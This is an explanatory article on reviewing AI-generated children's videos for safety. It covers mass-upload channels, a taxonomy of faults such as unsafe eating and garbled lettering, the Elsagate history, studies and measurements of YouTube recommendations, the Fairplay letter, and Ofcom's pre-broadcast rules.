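# Safety review of AI-generated media for children

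## AI-generated children's media and what a review must catch

AI-generated children's media means video, audio, pictures, stories or speech for children made entirely or mostly by generative models, the software that turns a written request into new text, images or sound. Most of the public debate is about video. Short animated songs, alphabet lessons and animal clips are now common on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, and toddlers watch them on a phone or the family television while a parent is busy. Critics call the worst of these videos "AI slop", meaning low-quality material mass-produced for clicks.

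A safety review checks an item against a written rule, and an item that breaks the rule counts as harmful. Pre-release review, by software or a person, happens before any child can see the item. In post-release moderation, a platform finds harmful items already on view through users' reports, sampling or rescanning, and removes them. Whether an item counts as harmful depends on the rule, since a clip that satisfies a platform's ban on gore may still break a broadcaster's rule against showing children dangerous stunts. Broadcasters designed their checks for studios that finish a handful of episodes a month, but one person using generative tools can finish that many in a few hours.

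### From prompt to upload

Software can do all five steps of making and publishing a children's video. A language model writes the script or lyrics, an image or video generator draws the scenes, a speech synthesiser supplies the voice, a music generator supplies the song, and a publishing program uploads the file on schedule. *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, contrasts this process with the older one, in which even a short clip needed a team to write, storyboard, draw, voice and edit it.

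Making AI-generated videos for children takes very little skill. Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) opens with Monique Hinton, a creator with more than a million followers, who asked ChatGPT for repetitive lyrics full of "la la" and "clap clap" and pasted them into a video generator. Minutes later Hinton, who was showing followers a way to make money, had a colourful reel of dancing children and animals.

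Each further video costs close to nothing. *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) lists several generators that give new users a limited number of free clips and then charge for more. Once someone has set up the chain, the next video needs a new prompt and some computing time, but no animator and no one to watch it. The lack of human review matters most for safety. Watching every video through before uploading it takes as long for the thousandth as for the first, so review is the one part of the work that doesn't get faster with volume, and a producer in a hurry has a strong reason to skip it.

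Income creates the same incentive, since views bring in advertising money. Producers don't know in advance which video the recommendation system will pick up, so some accounts vary the thumbnail, characters and scenes, see which version gets watched, and make more of that one.

### How much one channel can publish

Sullivan (2026), in *AI 'Slop' Is Flooding Children's Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed*, reported for the education news site The 74 that the YouTube channel Jo Jo Funland had posted more than 10,000 videos in the seven months since August 2025, or about 50 a day. At that rate, the channel publishes as many videos every eleven weeks as Sesame Street has put on YouTube in 20 years (about 3,900).

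In *5 Kinds of "Educational" AI Slop to Watch Out For*, Engelbrecht, who spent 25 years making children's media for Sesame Street, PBS Kids and Netflix, reports finding three more channels like this one "with next to no searching". The counts for Jo Jo Funland below run to 20 January 2026, and the last column gives views per video.

| Channel | Opened | Videos | Views | Views per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
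| Jo Jo Funland | 5 August 2025 | 7,770 | 3.1 million | about 400 |
| Animals Tots | 1 August 2025 | 7,860 | 2.3 million | about 290 |
| LalaloonyTV | 6 August 2025 | 4,053 | 1.5 million | about 370 |
| Bright Tunes | 24 August 2025 | 3,463 | 680,000 | about 200 |

张 reports that the Spanish newspaper El País found something similar. A channel of road-safety videos opened on 5 April 2025 and had uploaded more than 4,000 by spring 2026, around ten a day. Other accounts posted more than 60 videos, each over ten minutes long, within a few days. Watching one such batch at normal speed would take a reviewer more than ten hours.

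As the last column of the table shows, a typical video on these channels reaches a few hundred viewers, most of them presumably too young to read or file a complaint. Moderation that relies on reports after release may therefore miss these videos. When YouTube terminated seven channels over this material in March 2026, it was responding to Sullivan's article. Averages also hide the occasional hit, which producers hope to get by uploading thousands of videos. Engelbrecht found one, in which dinosaurs chase a baby, that gathered nearly 21 million views in two weeks.

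### Studios, anonymous channels and live generation

How much a reviewer can do depends on who makes the item and when, and three cases need keeping apart.

In a studio production made with AI, a company or named creator uses generators for part of the work and is responsible for the result. Engelbrecht works this way and believes a person must check every frame. In the panel discussion in Brookings Institution's *Behind the Screen* (2026), David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, suggested other uses, such as adapting a story to a child's reading level or translating it into dozens of languages. These studios produce little enough that people can watch all of it, if the studio pays them to.

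Mass uploads come from anonymous channels, known in the trade as "faceless" because the owner never appears on camera. Engelbrecht told Sullivan in an interview that the owners often use AI at every step, from choosing themes to publishing. It is quite possible that no adult sees a video before a child does.

With live generation, as in talking toys and story apps, the product creates its output while the child is using it, so nobody can check it first. Studio programmes can also use live generation. *Kids' cartoon characters that use AI to customize responses help children learn*, in The Conversation, describes a version of the science show *Elinor Wonders Why* that researchers built with PBS Kids. The cartoon rabbit asks why the ketchup won't leave the bottle and responds to the child's answer. A studio can vet the episode and the questions beforehand, but not any replies that a model generates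 instead of choosing from a prepared list.

### What goes wrong

Sullivan's central example is "Vroom Vroom! Car Ride Song", a Jo Jo Funland video whose title presents it as an educational nursery rhyme. It got almost 50,000 views in five months. Two cartoon children sing, "Red means stop, and green means right." They ride in the front of a moving car without seatbelts. Then the girl floats alongside the car while the boy sits in what looks like the hood, and the car travels backwards down a busy street. Later the pair walk in the middle of the road with traffic behind them.

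Some videos also show unsafe eating. Engelbrecht collected videos of a baby swallowing whole grapes, which can choke an infant, and of a baby eating honey, which can cause infant botulism. In an alphabet video, a photorealistic teacher eats a raw elderberry at the letter E, though elderberries are poisonous unless cooked. At J, for jelly, a woman uses her teeth to pull a banknote out of a jelly that also contains coins.

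Lettering comes out garbled because image generators often draw shapes that resemble writing but don't spell anything. A song about the 50 US states has captions reading "Conmecticut", "Oklolodia" and "Louggisslia" while the voice sings the names correctly. A video about vowels shows consonants. Engelbrecht found a string of letter-like squiggles on the side of an alphabet train in a video for children just learning their letters.

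AI-generated videos for children can also show distorted bodies. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, describes an "Old MacDonald" video in which a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. The Times found the clip among YouTube's recommendations for young children. Other videos are frightening, such as one with a T-Rex at the nursery window and another in which a sweet-faced baby bites an apple and oozes something red from the mouth.

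Most of this looks like carelessness, but some of it is deliberate. Pugnana describes TikTok videos in which cute, Pixar-like carrots saw potatoes apart until the organs come out, some with imagery imitating Islamic State propaganda. In July 2026, China's internet regulator began a four-month campaign partly against AI cartoons that parody classic characters, dwell on violence or horror, or encourage dangerous acts such as strangling, according to *La Administración del Ciberespacio de China eliminará los dibujos animados tóxicos* (2026). A review has to catch both careless and malicious videos, and it is often harder to write rules for the careless ones.

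### A taxonomy of 26 risks

*Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most systematic attempt to list these faults, a collection of videos called CAVSR for testing automated reviewers. (AIGC means AI-generated content.) Four researchers gathered the videos by hand from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote, taking only those with both an AI label and a tag such as "children" or "early education". The final set has 605 videos, which doesn't quite match the paper's account of the screening, because removing 25 videos from the initial 650 leaves 625.

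Three experts in child education then studied sample videos, discussed the boundaries between categories over several rounds, and settled on six broad categories containing 26 specific labels. They organised the list by how a video might harm a child of about three to six, not by its topic. A video might induce a dangerous act, upset the child, teach something false, or distort the child's values. Each expert labelled every video separately, using as many labels as applied, and the three discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

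The most common labels included two for malformed bodies, "Distorted Biological Appearance" and "Body Cognition Error", along with "Dangerous Behavior Imitation", "Missing Safety Cues", "Horror Element Exposure", "Negative Emotional Rendering" and "Logical Paradoxes and Confusion". The last would fit a video in which a child turns into a balloon while crossing a road. Cybersecurity risks, sensitive topics and racial or cultural discrimination were rare. Mi and colleagues link the common faults to known weaknesses of video generators, which struggle to keep anatomy consistent from frame to frame and to keep a series of actions logical.

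These frequencies come from a sample that the researchers selected by tags, which leaves out uploaders who hide their use of AI. Those uploaders may well be the careless or malicious ones. CAVSR is therefore more useful as a checklist of faults than as a measure of how common each one is.

### Why a filter for sex and violence lets these through

Filters for online video were mostly developed around an adult's idea of a violation, so they look for things that should not be there, such as nudity, blood or weapons. The examples here contain different kinds of problems. Showing a baby with uncut grapes is hazardous, though neither the baby nor the grapes would be a problem alone. The car song leaves out a seatbelt. "Green means right" contains no bad word, and a filter would need information about traffic lights to detect that it is false. The singer pronounces Louisiana correctly, so the mistake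 can be found only by comparing the soundtrack with the caption.

Engelbrecht notes that the errors sometimes appear midway through a video, so a parent who previews only the first few seconds would miss them, and software that samples a few frames could miss them too. TikTok prohibits extreme violence, but Pugnana found that the deliberately violent fruit videos were getting past its moderation, perhaps because their cartoon style makes them look innocent.

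Children's cartoons have always distorted bodies and physics on purpose, so a stricter filter will reject some good programmes. A rule strict enough to catch the horse with arms will also catch some cartoon pigs that walk on two legs. Mi and colleagues' own reviewing system flagged a cartoon pig for moving stiffly.

### How strong the evidence of developmental harm is

Much of the public alarm rests on expert opinion. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, told Sullivan that such videos would wire young brains "in incorrect ways". Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay argues that preschoolers are still working out how balls roll and how animals are born, so they take a teleporting ball as information about how balls behave. Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician at the University of Michigan, told the Brookings panel that small children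 may get used to watching a feed passively. The Canadian Paediatric Society's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* guidance recommends no AI video for children under five. These experts know children well and their reasoning is plausible, but none of them was reporting a measurement of what AI video does.

*Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children's cognitive resources* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Ashley Hinten, Damian Scarf and Kana Imuta of studies that tested children straight after they watched a short period of television. Across 19 studies and 1,431 children, fast cutting had no significant overall effect on attention and self-control, but across 16 studies and 1,297 children, shows full of impossible events lowered scores. Hinten called the difference "not especially large" and thinks it is short-lived. Results varied a great deal, and some studies found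 that fantasy helped. A separate systematic review, *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention*, also links fantastical events to weaker inhibitory control (the ability to hold back an impulse) and finds the evidence on pace unclear.

The studies counted talking animals and magical transformations as fantasy, so the fantasy result covers much respected children's television as well as AI slop, which is full of impossible events. A reviewer therefore can't use it to decide which of the two to block.

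Human-made videos on YouTube did not set a high standard either. *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* (Woods, McClure and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,032 videos that two-year-olds had watched, drawn from viewing histories from 2022 to 2024. Of the videos that could be judged on educational content, only 16.7 percent were strong. The children's scores on self-control tests were not linked to the kind of video they watched. The study did not record whether videos were AI-made, and because it covered one age group at one point in time, it cannot establish long-term effects.

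Headlines about AI video have gone further than the research. In August 2026, Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026) attributed that warning to a new study. The study is Pugnana's essay on fruit gore, published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network. Pugnana and two colleagues at an Italian centre for terrorism research monitored TikTok and described what they saw, but they tested no children. They claimed that the clips "may make violence seem funny, normal or even exciting to emulate". The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI 'slop' to 'brain rot'* made the same objection within days, and added that controlled, long-term research on the question is still missing.

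By contrast, researchers in one experiment concluded that talking with an AI-assisted character helped children learn. More than 200 children aged four to seven watched *Elinor Wonders Why*, some of them with an AI-assisted rabbit that asks questions, as Tech & Learning's *AI-Generated Characters Help Students Learn From TV, According to Harvard-Led Research* describes. That was a studio product with a learning goal, so the result is not a defence of Jo Jo Funland.

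The case for reviewing these videos is strongest where it depends least on developmental science. Honey can give a baby botulism, so a rule against showing babies eating it needs no further study, whatever research on attention finds. A rule against surreal imagery in itself has much weaker support.

### Measuring a check

Three numbers describe how a check performs. Prevalence is the share of items entering the check that are harmful under the rule in use. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the check lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags.

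Suppose 1,000 videos arrive, 20 days' output for a channel like Jo Jo Funland, and that 5 percent of them break the rule. That makes 50 harmful videos and 950 acceptable ones. A check with a miss rate of 20 percent catches 40 of the harmful videos and passes 10. If its false alarm rate is 10 percent, it also flags 95 acceptable videos. Somebody now has 135 flagged videos to sort through, of which fewer than a third are really harmful. Meanwhile 865 videos go out, and the 10 bad ones among them make up about 1.2 percent. That last figure is the leakage, the share of released items that turn out to be harmful. With prevalence p, miss rate m and false alarm rate f, and with every flagged video held back,

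leakage = (p × m) / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f)).

Leakage depends on the prevalence of harmful videos as well as on the check. If prevalence rises from 5 to 20 percent and the check stays the same, leakage rises from 1.2 to 5.3 percent. With ten times as many videos at 5 percent prevalence, leakage stays at 1.2 percent, but 100 harmful videos enter circulation and someone has to review 1,350 flags.

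The 5 percent in this example is a plausible assumption. Woods and colleagues found clearly negative behaviour, such as violence or persistent mockery, in 5.7 percent of the videos they could judge for it, but toddlers had watched those videos mostly before the surge in AI uploads. The figures that circulate about AI slop don't measure safety violations, since plenty of slop is dull without breaking any safety rule. For example, The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* reports that Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools, classed 57 percent of the children's TikTok videos it sampled as slop. Measuring the actual prevalence would require a random sample of uploads and a named rule to judge them by.

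## Children's videos published first and checked later, 2016 to 2026

A broadcaster decides whether a programme is fit for children before showing it, but YouTube usually publishes a video soon after someone uploads it and reviews it only if software flags it, a viewer reports it, or somebody outside the company complains loudly enough. YouTube could hardly have grown as it did without publishing first, because no staff could watch everything its users upload. But this model serves toddlers badly, because they see bad videos before YouTube reviews them and don't report what they see.

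Publishing children's videos first and checking them later has run into serious problems twice, first in the Elsagate scandal of 2017 and again since about 2025, when AI-generated videos began to fill children's feeds.

### The Elsagate videos

Elsagate is the name internet users gave to a large number of videos that looked like children's entertainment but contained violence, sexual themes or frightening scenes. The name combines Elsa, a heroine of Disney's film *Frozen*, with "-gate", the usual suffix for a scandal. Channels of this kind had existed since 2014. Webs and Tiaras, which opened in March 2016, showed adults dressed as Spider-Man, Elsa and the Joker acting out bizarre short scenes to music. The videos had no dialogue, so children in any country could follow them. Nearly identical channels soon appeared, including Toy Monster and The Kids Club.

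Many of the sketches were only silly, but in others Elsa gave birth or Spider-Man injected her with a brightly coloured liquid. Some animated imitations were nastier. In March 2017 the BBC described a fake Peppa Pig cartoon in which a dentist painfully pulls out Peppa's teeth, and another in which she burns down an occupied house.

Making counterfeit cartoons was still fairly labour-intensive. The New York Times linked one channel that showed them, Super Zeus TV, to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City, and a man who worked for the site said a team of about 100 people produced the videos.

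Uploaders reached children by making their videos resemble genuine shows. They packed titles and tags with character names and phrases that parents type, such as "learn colors" and "nursery rhymes", so a search for a real show could also return an imitation. The thumbnail, the still picture that represents a video in a list, often looked innocent. YouTube's recommendations then spread the imitations further. *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to mimicry. It explains that a video that copies a popular cartoon's characters and keywords looks like a sensible next video for a child who has just watched that cartoon. The views also earned money through automatically placed advertisements.

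### Exposure and removal in 2017

Journalists wrote about these videos for more than a year before YouTube removed them in bulk. The Guardian covered Webs and Tiaras in June 2016, and The Verge, The Awl, the BBC and CTV News ran pieces in February and March 2017. In June 2017 YouTube changed its rules so that videos showing family characters in violent or offensive situations would earn no advertising revenue, but the rule did not remove the videos. Over the summer the Reddit forum r/ElsaGate drew tens of thousands of members, who collected examples.

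On 4 November 2017, the New York Times reported that startling videos were slipping past the filters of YouTube Kids, YouTube's separate app for young children. Two days later the writer James Bridle published an essay, "Something is wrong on the internet", about videos that seemed made to frighten or exploit children. Bridle also noticed that producers were chasing keywords so closely that videos with real actors had started to look machine-made.

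Bridle singled out Toy Freaks, a channel on which Greg Chism, a single father, filmed his two young daughters in gross-out scenes that sometimes left them scared or crying. YouTube terminated the channel later that month under a child-endangerment rule it had recently revised in response to press coverage. By then Toy Freaks had more than 8.5 million subscribers and was among the 100 most-viewed channels on the site. Police in Illinois and Missouri looked at the case and brought no charges. According to Chism's account in a 2026 book by the journalist Jon Ronson, YouTube had enrolled him in an online course, given him an adviser and encouraged the kind of content and titles he used.

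On 22 November, YouTube vice president Wright announced in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that the company had terminated over 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos. It would now remove videos that might endanger a child even if the uploader meant no harm. It would also restrict videos that put family characters in adult situations to logged-in viewers over 18, and use software to find suspect videos and send them to human reviewers. Wright added that YouTube had taken advertising off 3 million videos since June and off another 500,000 after tightening the rule.

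Five days later the company gave BuzzFeed News larger totals: more than 270 accounts closed and over 150,000 videos taken down. People still quote the second number as the size of the Elsagate purge, which it probably overstates because the clean-up also covered other inappropriate videos involving children. It is also easy to confuse with a figure from December, when YouTube's chief executive, Wojcicki, wrote in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform* that the company had removed "over 150,000" videos for violent extremism since June.

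Wojcicki promised that in 2018 more than 10,000 people across Google would work on content that might break its rules. Axios' *Google plans to have 10,000 human content reviewers in 2018* (2017) noted that advertisers had boycotted YouTube twice that year, once over terrorist videos and once over children's content, and that the company had promised more human review each time. Wojcicki also said that software had flagged 98 percent of the extremist videos YouTube removed, and that the company was training similar software for child safety. The 98 percent figure excludes extremist videos that nobody caught, so it can't show what share YouTube missed.

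### Measuring what was left

Papadamou and colleagues tried to measure how many such videos were still on YouTube. They gathered at least some of their sample in November 2018, and YouTube's search returns only videos that are still online, so the videos they found had not been removed in the purge.

The team started from four kinds of video. They found the first kind through r/ElsaGate, using 64 search phrases from the titles of videos posted there and 33 channels its members had named. They found ordinary children's videos using 83 phrases from a Reddit forum that lists full cartoons. The other two kinds were random videos and the most popular videos in five countries. From each starting video, the team followed YouTube's top ten recommendations for up to three steps, which added about 845,000 videos.

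People then labelled about 5,000 of these. For each video, two of the researchers and one of 76 undergraduates with no special training chose from four labels. "Suitable" meant appropriate for children aged one to five and of interest to them. "Disturbing" meant that the video targeted toddlers but would earn an American film rating of PG or above, for instance because of sexual hints, children hitting each other, horror sounds or scary scenes such as injections. "Restricted" covered adult material not aimed at toddlers, and "irrelevant" covered harmless videos that would not interest a toddler. The team dropped the 4 percent of videos that got three different labels, which left 4,797.

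The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.60. Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Given how the labels were divided in the final set, chance agreement would be about 31 percent, so a kappa of 0.60 means that any two annotators chose the same label roughly 72 percent of the time. The two researchers agreed somewhat more, with a kappa of 0.69. People often disagreed about what was fit for a toddler, even with a written definition and the whole video available.

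| Where the videos came from | Labelled | Disturbing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ElsaGate phrases and channels, and some of their recommendations | 2,380 | 857 | 36% |
| Ordinary cartoon and children's searches | 961 | 47 | 4.9% |
| Random videos | 966 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Most popular videos | 490 | 20 | 4.1% |

The first row is a poor guide to YouTube as a whole, because the team searched where parents had already complained. The second is more useful because it comes from a random sample of the results for phrases such as "tom and jerry episode" and "learn colors for kids". Nearly one video in twenty broke the researchers' rule, but the rule was strict and also covered PG-rated scares, which are much milder than the fake dentist.

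To judge the rest of the collection, Papadamou and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. It used each video's title, tags, thumbnail, viewing statistics and details such as length, but not the footage. It chose the correct one of four labels 64.0 percent of the time, and the thumbnail alone gave almost the same accuracy. Merging the labels into "appropriate" and "inappropriate" raised accuracy to 84.3 percent. A program that approved every video would have scored 71.9 percent, the share of labelled videos that were appropriate.

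This classifier judged 1.1 percent of 233,337 Elsagate-related videos to be inappropriate. The term "Elsagate-related" is loose here, because all but 1,074 of the videos were recommendations up to three clicks from the starting set, and many had nothing to do with Elsa or Spider-Man. The figure was 0.45 percent for the collection that grew from ordinary children's searches.

### The simulated toddler

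The most quoted result, that a toddler has a 3.5 percent chance of meeting an inappropriate video within ten clicks, comes from a simulation, not from observing toddlers. A program entered a search phrase, picked one of the top ten results at random, then picked one of that video's recommendations at random, and continued for ten steps while the classifier judged each video. It did this 100 times for each phrase. For searches based on the r/ElsaGate phrases, with rude words removed, 3.5 percent of these walks included at least one video the classifier flagged. For the ordinary children's phrases, the share was 1.3 percent. Most of the flagged videos appeared at the first step.

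Unlike the program, children don't click at random. They pick bright thumbnails and characters they know, which could lead them towards the imitations or back to the real Peppa Pig. The program also searched the main YouTube site, because YouTube gives researchers no comparable way to collect videos from YouTube Kids, and it covered only one sitting. If each sitting carried an independent 3.5 percent chance of showing a child at least one flagged video, the chance over 30 sittings would be about 66 percent. At 1.3 percent, it would be about 32 percent. Children watch the same things over and over, so the sittings aren't independent and these figures are only a guide.

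The bigger problem is that the classifier missed many disturbing videos. Papadamou and colleagues inspected all 338 videos it had flagged during the walks and found that 84.6 percent, or about 286, were disturbing. They also inspected 300 of the 176,619 it had passed as appropriate and found that 1.6 percent were disturbing. At that rate, it passed about 2,800 disturbing videos, roughly ten for every one it caught. The exact ratio is uncertain because the sample contained only about five disturbing videos, but even if the true share were 0.5 percent, the missed videos would outnumber the caught ones three to one. The 3.5 percent may therefore well be too low, perhaps by several times, for the searches it describes.

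The researchers also checked whether YouTube had dealt with the videos that people had labelled. By 10 May 2019, 20.5 percent of the disturbing videos had gone offline, and YouTube had age-restricted 6.9 percent of those that remained. The 20.5 percent includes videos that uploaders deleted themselves. Since 9.65 percent of the suitable videos had also gone offline, perhaps half of the disturbing videos that went offline did so for reasons other than being disturbing.

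The disturbing videos had been uploaded a mean of 942 days before May 2019. This average includes videos that nobody had removed, so it does not measure how long YouTube took to remove them. Papadamou and colleagues calculated it to test whether YouTube could be excused because the videos were too new for anyone to have found them, but their average age was more than two and a half years.

### Between the scandals

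After 2017 the worst videos became harder to find, though similar ones kept appearing. In March 2021 Wired found dozens of grotesque animations aimed at fans of the games Minecraft and Among Us. Wired did not consider them a direct repeat of Elsagate, because they were not on YouTube Kids and much of the shocking material appeared only in the thumbnails. In 2022 Newsweek reported on videos that mixed characters from horror games with drugs and school shootings. YouTube replied that nobody had found this content in YouTube Kids, the app it recommends for children under 13. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital safety at the London School of Economics, thought this was not enough, because children could still reach the videos in the main app.

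Google's 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission concerned children's data and left the publish-first model in place.

### The New York Times review of February 2026

Researchers noticed the AI videos before most of the press did. One member of the Brookings (2026) panel runs a laboratory that asks parents for links to the YouTube videos their toddlers have watched and codes the videos for quality. The panellist recalled that there had always been vacuous computer-made cartoons, but that some had started to make no sense by the time a New York Times reporter got in touch.

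Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* describes how the Times tested YouTube's recommendations. Over several weeks, at different times of day, the Times opened a private browser and watched videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms. Rachel. It then scrolled for 15 minutes at a time through the Shorts (YouTube's brief vertical videos) that the site recommended. Reviewers checked more than 1,000 videos by eye for YouTube's "altered or synthetic content" label or for visual errors, and ran an AI detector as a further check.

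In one 15-minute session, which began with CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40 percent of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. This is the figure that spread, but Lajka presents it as the result of a single session and gives no matching figure for the others. The AI clips ran for about 30 seconds at most, so the session might have held a few dozen videos, and the 40 percent may rest on a dozen or two. The session is good evidence that a child could be shown many AI videos straight after an ordinary nursery rhyme, but not of how often that happens.

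The Times sent YouTube five channels as examples. YouTube blocked all five from YouTube Kids and suspended them from its Partner Program, which pays creators a share of advertising revenue. It also removed three hyperrealistic AI videos from YouTube Kids after the Times pointed them out. Under its child safety rules, it deleted one video in which someone chases animals that change colour after an injection. The Times found similar videos still up on the same channel.

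### Kapwing's new accounts

Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* supplied the other number in the 2026 debate. In October 2025, staff at the video-editing company opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through the first 500 Shorts. They counted 104 AI-generated videos (21 percent) and classed 165 (33 percent) as "brainrot", which they defined as compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video that is often AI-made. None of the first 16 Shorts fell into either group. The test used only one account, which was not set up as a child's.

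In May 2026 Kapwing did the same on TikTok and found that 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59 percent, were AI slop, according to its *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. Staff also checked 2,000 videos featured on the pages for popular children's tags, which produced the 57 percent figure for children's videos. The share varied widely by tag, from about one in ten under #babytok to 97 of 100 under #cartoonkids.

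Kapwing's conclusion that TikTok serves nearly three times as much slop as YouTube is based on a shaky comparison. The tests were seven months apart, with one account on each platform, and the TikTok test counted any video with obvious AI visuals as slop, regardless of quality. A tag page also shows only videos whose uploaders chose that tag, so it may differ from what a child sees while scrolling.

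### The Fairplay letter

On 1 April 2026 the American campaign group Fairplay sent an open letter to Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, and Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. Fairplay's *YouTube* (2026), the press release for the letter, counts 135 organisations and 102 individual experts among the signers, including the American Federation of Teachers, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Jenny Radesky. They made six demands:

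1. YouTube should clearly label all AI-generated content.
2. It should keep AI-generated content out of YouTube Kids.
3. On the main site, it should prohibit AI-generated videos that are "Made for Kids", YouTube's designation for child-directed videos.
4. Its algorithm should not recommend AI-generated content to anyone under 18.
5. Parents should have a switch for AI content, set to off by default, that works even when the child searches for it.
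6. Google should stop investing in AI-generated videos for children.

The last demand followed Google's $1 million investment in Animaj, a studio that uses AI to animate children's videos. The second and third would exclude carefully checked studio productions along with the mass uploads, because they depend on how a video was made, regardless of what it shows. Fairplay justifies these broad restrictions by arguing that nobody has shown AI videos to be good for young children. In the letter, quoted in Levine's *Google faces calls to prohibit AI videos for kids on YouTube*, the signers accuse YouTube of taking part in an "uncontrolled experiment". They are right that the research is missing, but that doesn't show the videos are harmful.

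Fairplay was less careful with its numbers. Its press release turns three narrow measurements into general ones.

| Figure | What it measured | How Fairplay used it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | One 15-minute session by the Times, after one CoComelon video | The share of recommended videos after popular preschool shows |
| 21% | The first 500 Shorts on one new Kapwing account | The share of all new users' recommended Shorts |
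| $4.25 million | Kapwing's estimate of one Indian channel's yearly income, from its view count | What the top AI slop channels for children earn in a year |

The Indian channel, Bandar Apna Dost, features a realistic monkey in comic and dramatic human situations. Kapwing doesn't describe it as a children's channel and didn't establish that it was receiving any advertising money.

YouTube's spokesperson, Boot Bullwinkle, replied that the company limits AI-generated content in YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels" and that parents can block channels. On the main site, Bullwinkle said, YouTube labels content made with its own AI tools and requires creators to disclose realistic AI content. The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026) notes that creators don't have to disclose AI in clearly unrealistic videos, including animation. This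 exempts most of the videos in dispute. Many of the viewers also can't read labels. YouTube said it was developing labels for YouTube Kids but gave no date.

Bullwinkle also told Gioino (2026), in *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids*, that the 15 channels in the Times article were not on YouTube Kids. Lajka reports sending YouTube five channels, which YouTube then blocked from the app. A channel that was off the app in April may therefore have been on it before the Times contacted YouTube. YouTube gave Newsweek much the same defence in 2022, and Livingstone's objection still applies. One mother in Lajka's article used her own account on the main app to occupy her two-year-old while she cooked, and the child soon learned to scroll through Shorts.

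### Patterns common to both periods

In both periods YouTube's most visible removals came after someone outside the company had published or sent in examples. Rachel Franz of Fairplay complained to Gioino that YouTube seemed to act on the channels that had press coverage, and called this a "Band-Aid approach". The record mostly supports Franz, including YouTube's termination of seven channels in March 2026 after Sullivan's article. But outsiders hear about removals mainly when a journalist is involved, and YouTube must take down many videos that nobody writes about. The disturbing videos in the 2019 study went offline at about twice the rate of the suitable ones. In January 2026 YouTube also terminated 16 AI channels for "inauthentic content", according to The Next Web, after they had collected 4.7 billion views. That sweep doesn't seem to have been confined to children's videos.

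Tags, categories, likes and thumbnails did not reliably distinguish harmful videos from suitable ones. Papadamou and colleagues found the same tags on both kinds, and found disturbing videos filed under Education and Music. The disturbing videos even had a higher share of likes, which the researchers took as a sign of manipulation. In their ordinary children's sample, every video whose thumbnail an image-recognition service had marked as violent was suitable, and the ones they checked showed things like Tom hitting Jerry. AI makes harmful videos easier to pass off as suitable, because Elsagate uploaders had to disguise disturbing videos, whereas a generator produces the look of a nice cartoon by default, with the mistakes in the content. Lajka reports that some of the AI videos were seamless enough to get past a casual viewer.

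Advertising also paid for quantity in both periods, and YouTube responded each time partly by cutting off the money. Bullwinkle told Levine that mass-producing low-quality content "is not a viable business strategy on YouTube", but Levine found creators sharing tutorials on how to build a business out of videos for toddlers and babies. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan, told Lajka that making AI videos for children had become a full-time job. One person can now do this work for a living, whereas Super Zeus TV needed about 100 people. Hassan, who learned the tools alone, pointed out that children's television also relies heavily on visual effects, and nothing in the account suggests malice.

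In 2019, Papadamou and colleagues wrote that they saw no reason to expect the problem to end by itself, because production was automated and advertising money was easy to earn. Cutting off the money can also penalise the wrong people. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports complaints from people who make their own videos but never show their faces, and who say the crackdown on AI channels is penalising them.

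## Checking children's programmes before broadcast

Several people at a broadcaster check a children's programme at different stages, from the first brief to the finished episode, and complaints after transmission catch some of what they miss. A platform could easily copy the written rules, but much of the protection comes from conditions that a platform lacks. A children's channel shows few programmes, buys them repeatedly from producers it knows, and can lose the licence it needs to broadcast.

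### One episode, from brief to complaint

An invented example is an eleven-minute cartoon for three- to five-year-olds in which a family drives to the seaside for a picnic. It starts as a brief, in which a commissioning editor at the channel and a production company agree on the age of the audience, the subject and what a child should get out of the story. The age affects everything that follows, because British rules are strictest for programmes made mainly for children. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, sets those rules, and its *Section one* (2021) is the part of the Broadcasting Code that protects under-eighteens.

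The script notes come next. Suppose that in the first draft the youngest child unbuckles, climbs into the front seat for a jar of honey and feeds some to the baby. A script editor who knows the code will question this scene. Under Rule 1.13, children's programmes must not show dangerous behaviour that children could easily copy unless there is "strong editorial justification". A joke is unlikely to meet that standard, but an episode about car safety might if it showed the mistake in order to correct it.

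| Rule | What it covers | What broadcasters must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Material that might seriously impair a young person's development | Never show it |
| 1.7 | Content that may distress some children | Give clear information about it where appropriate, before 9 pm |
| 1.10 | Illegal drugs, smoking, solvents, misuse of alcohol | Keep it out of children's programmes without strong justification |
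| 1.12 | Violence, physical or verbal, that children could easily copy with harmful results | The same |
| 1.13 | Dangerous behaviour that children could easily copy with harmful results | The same |
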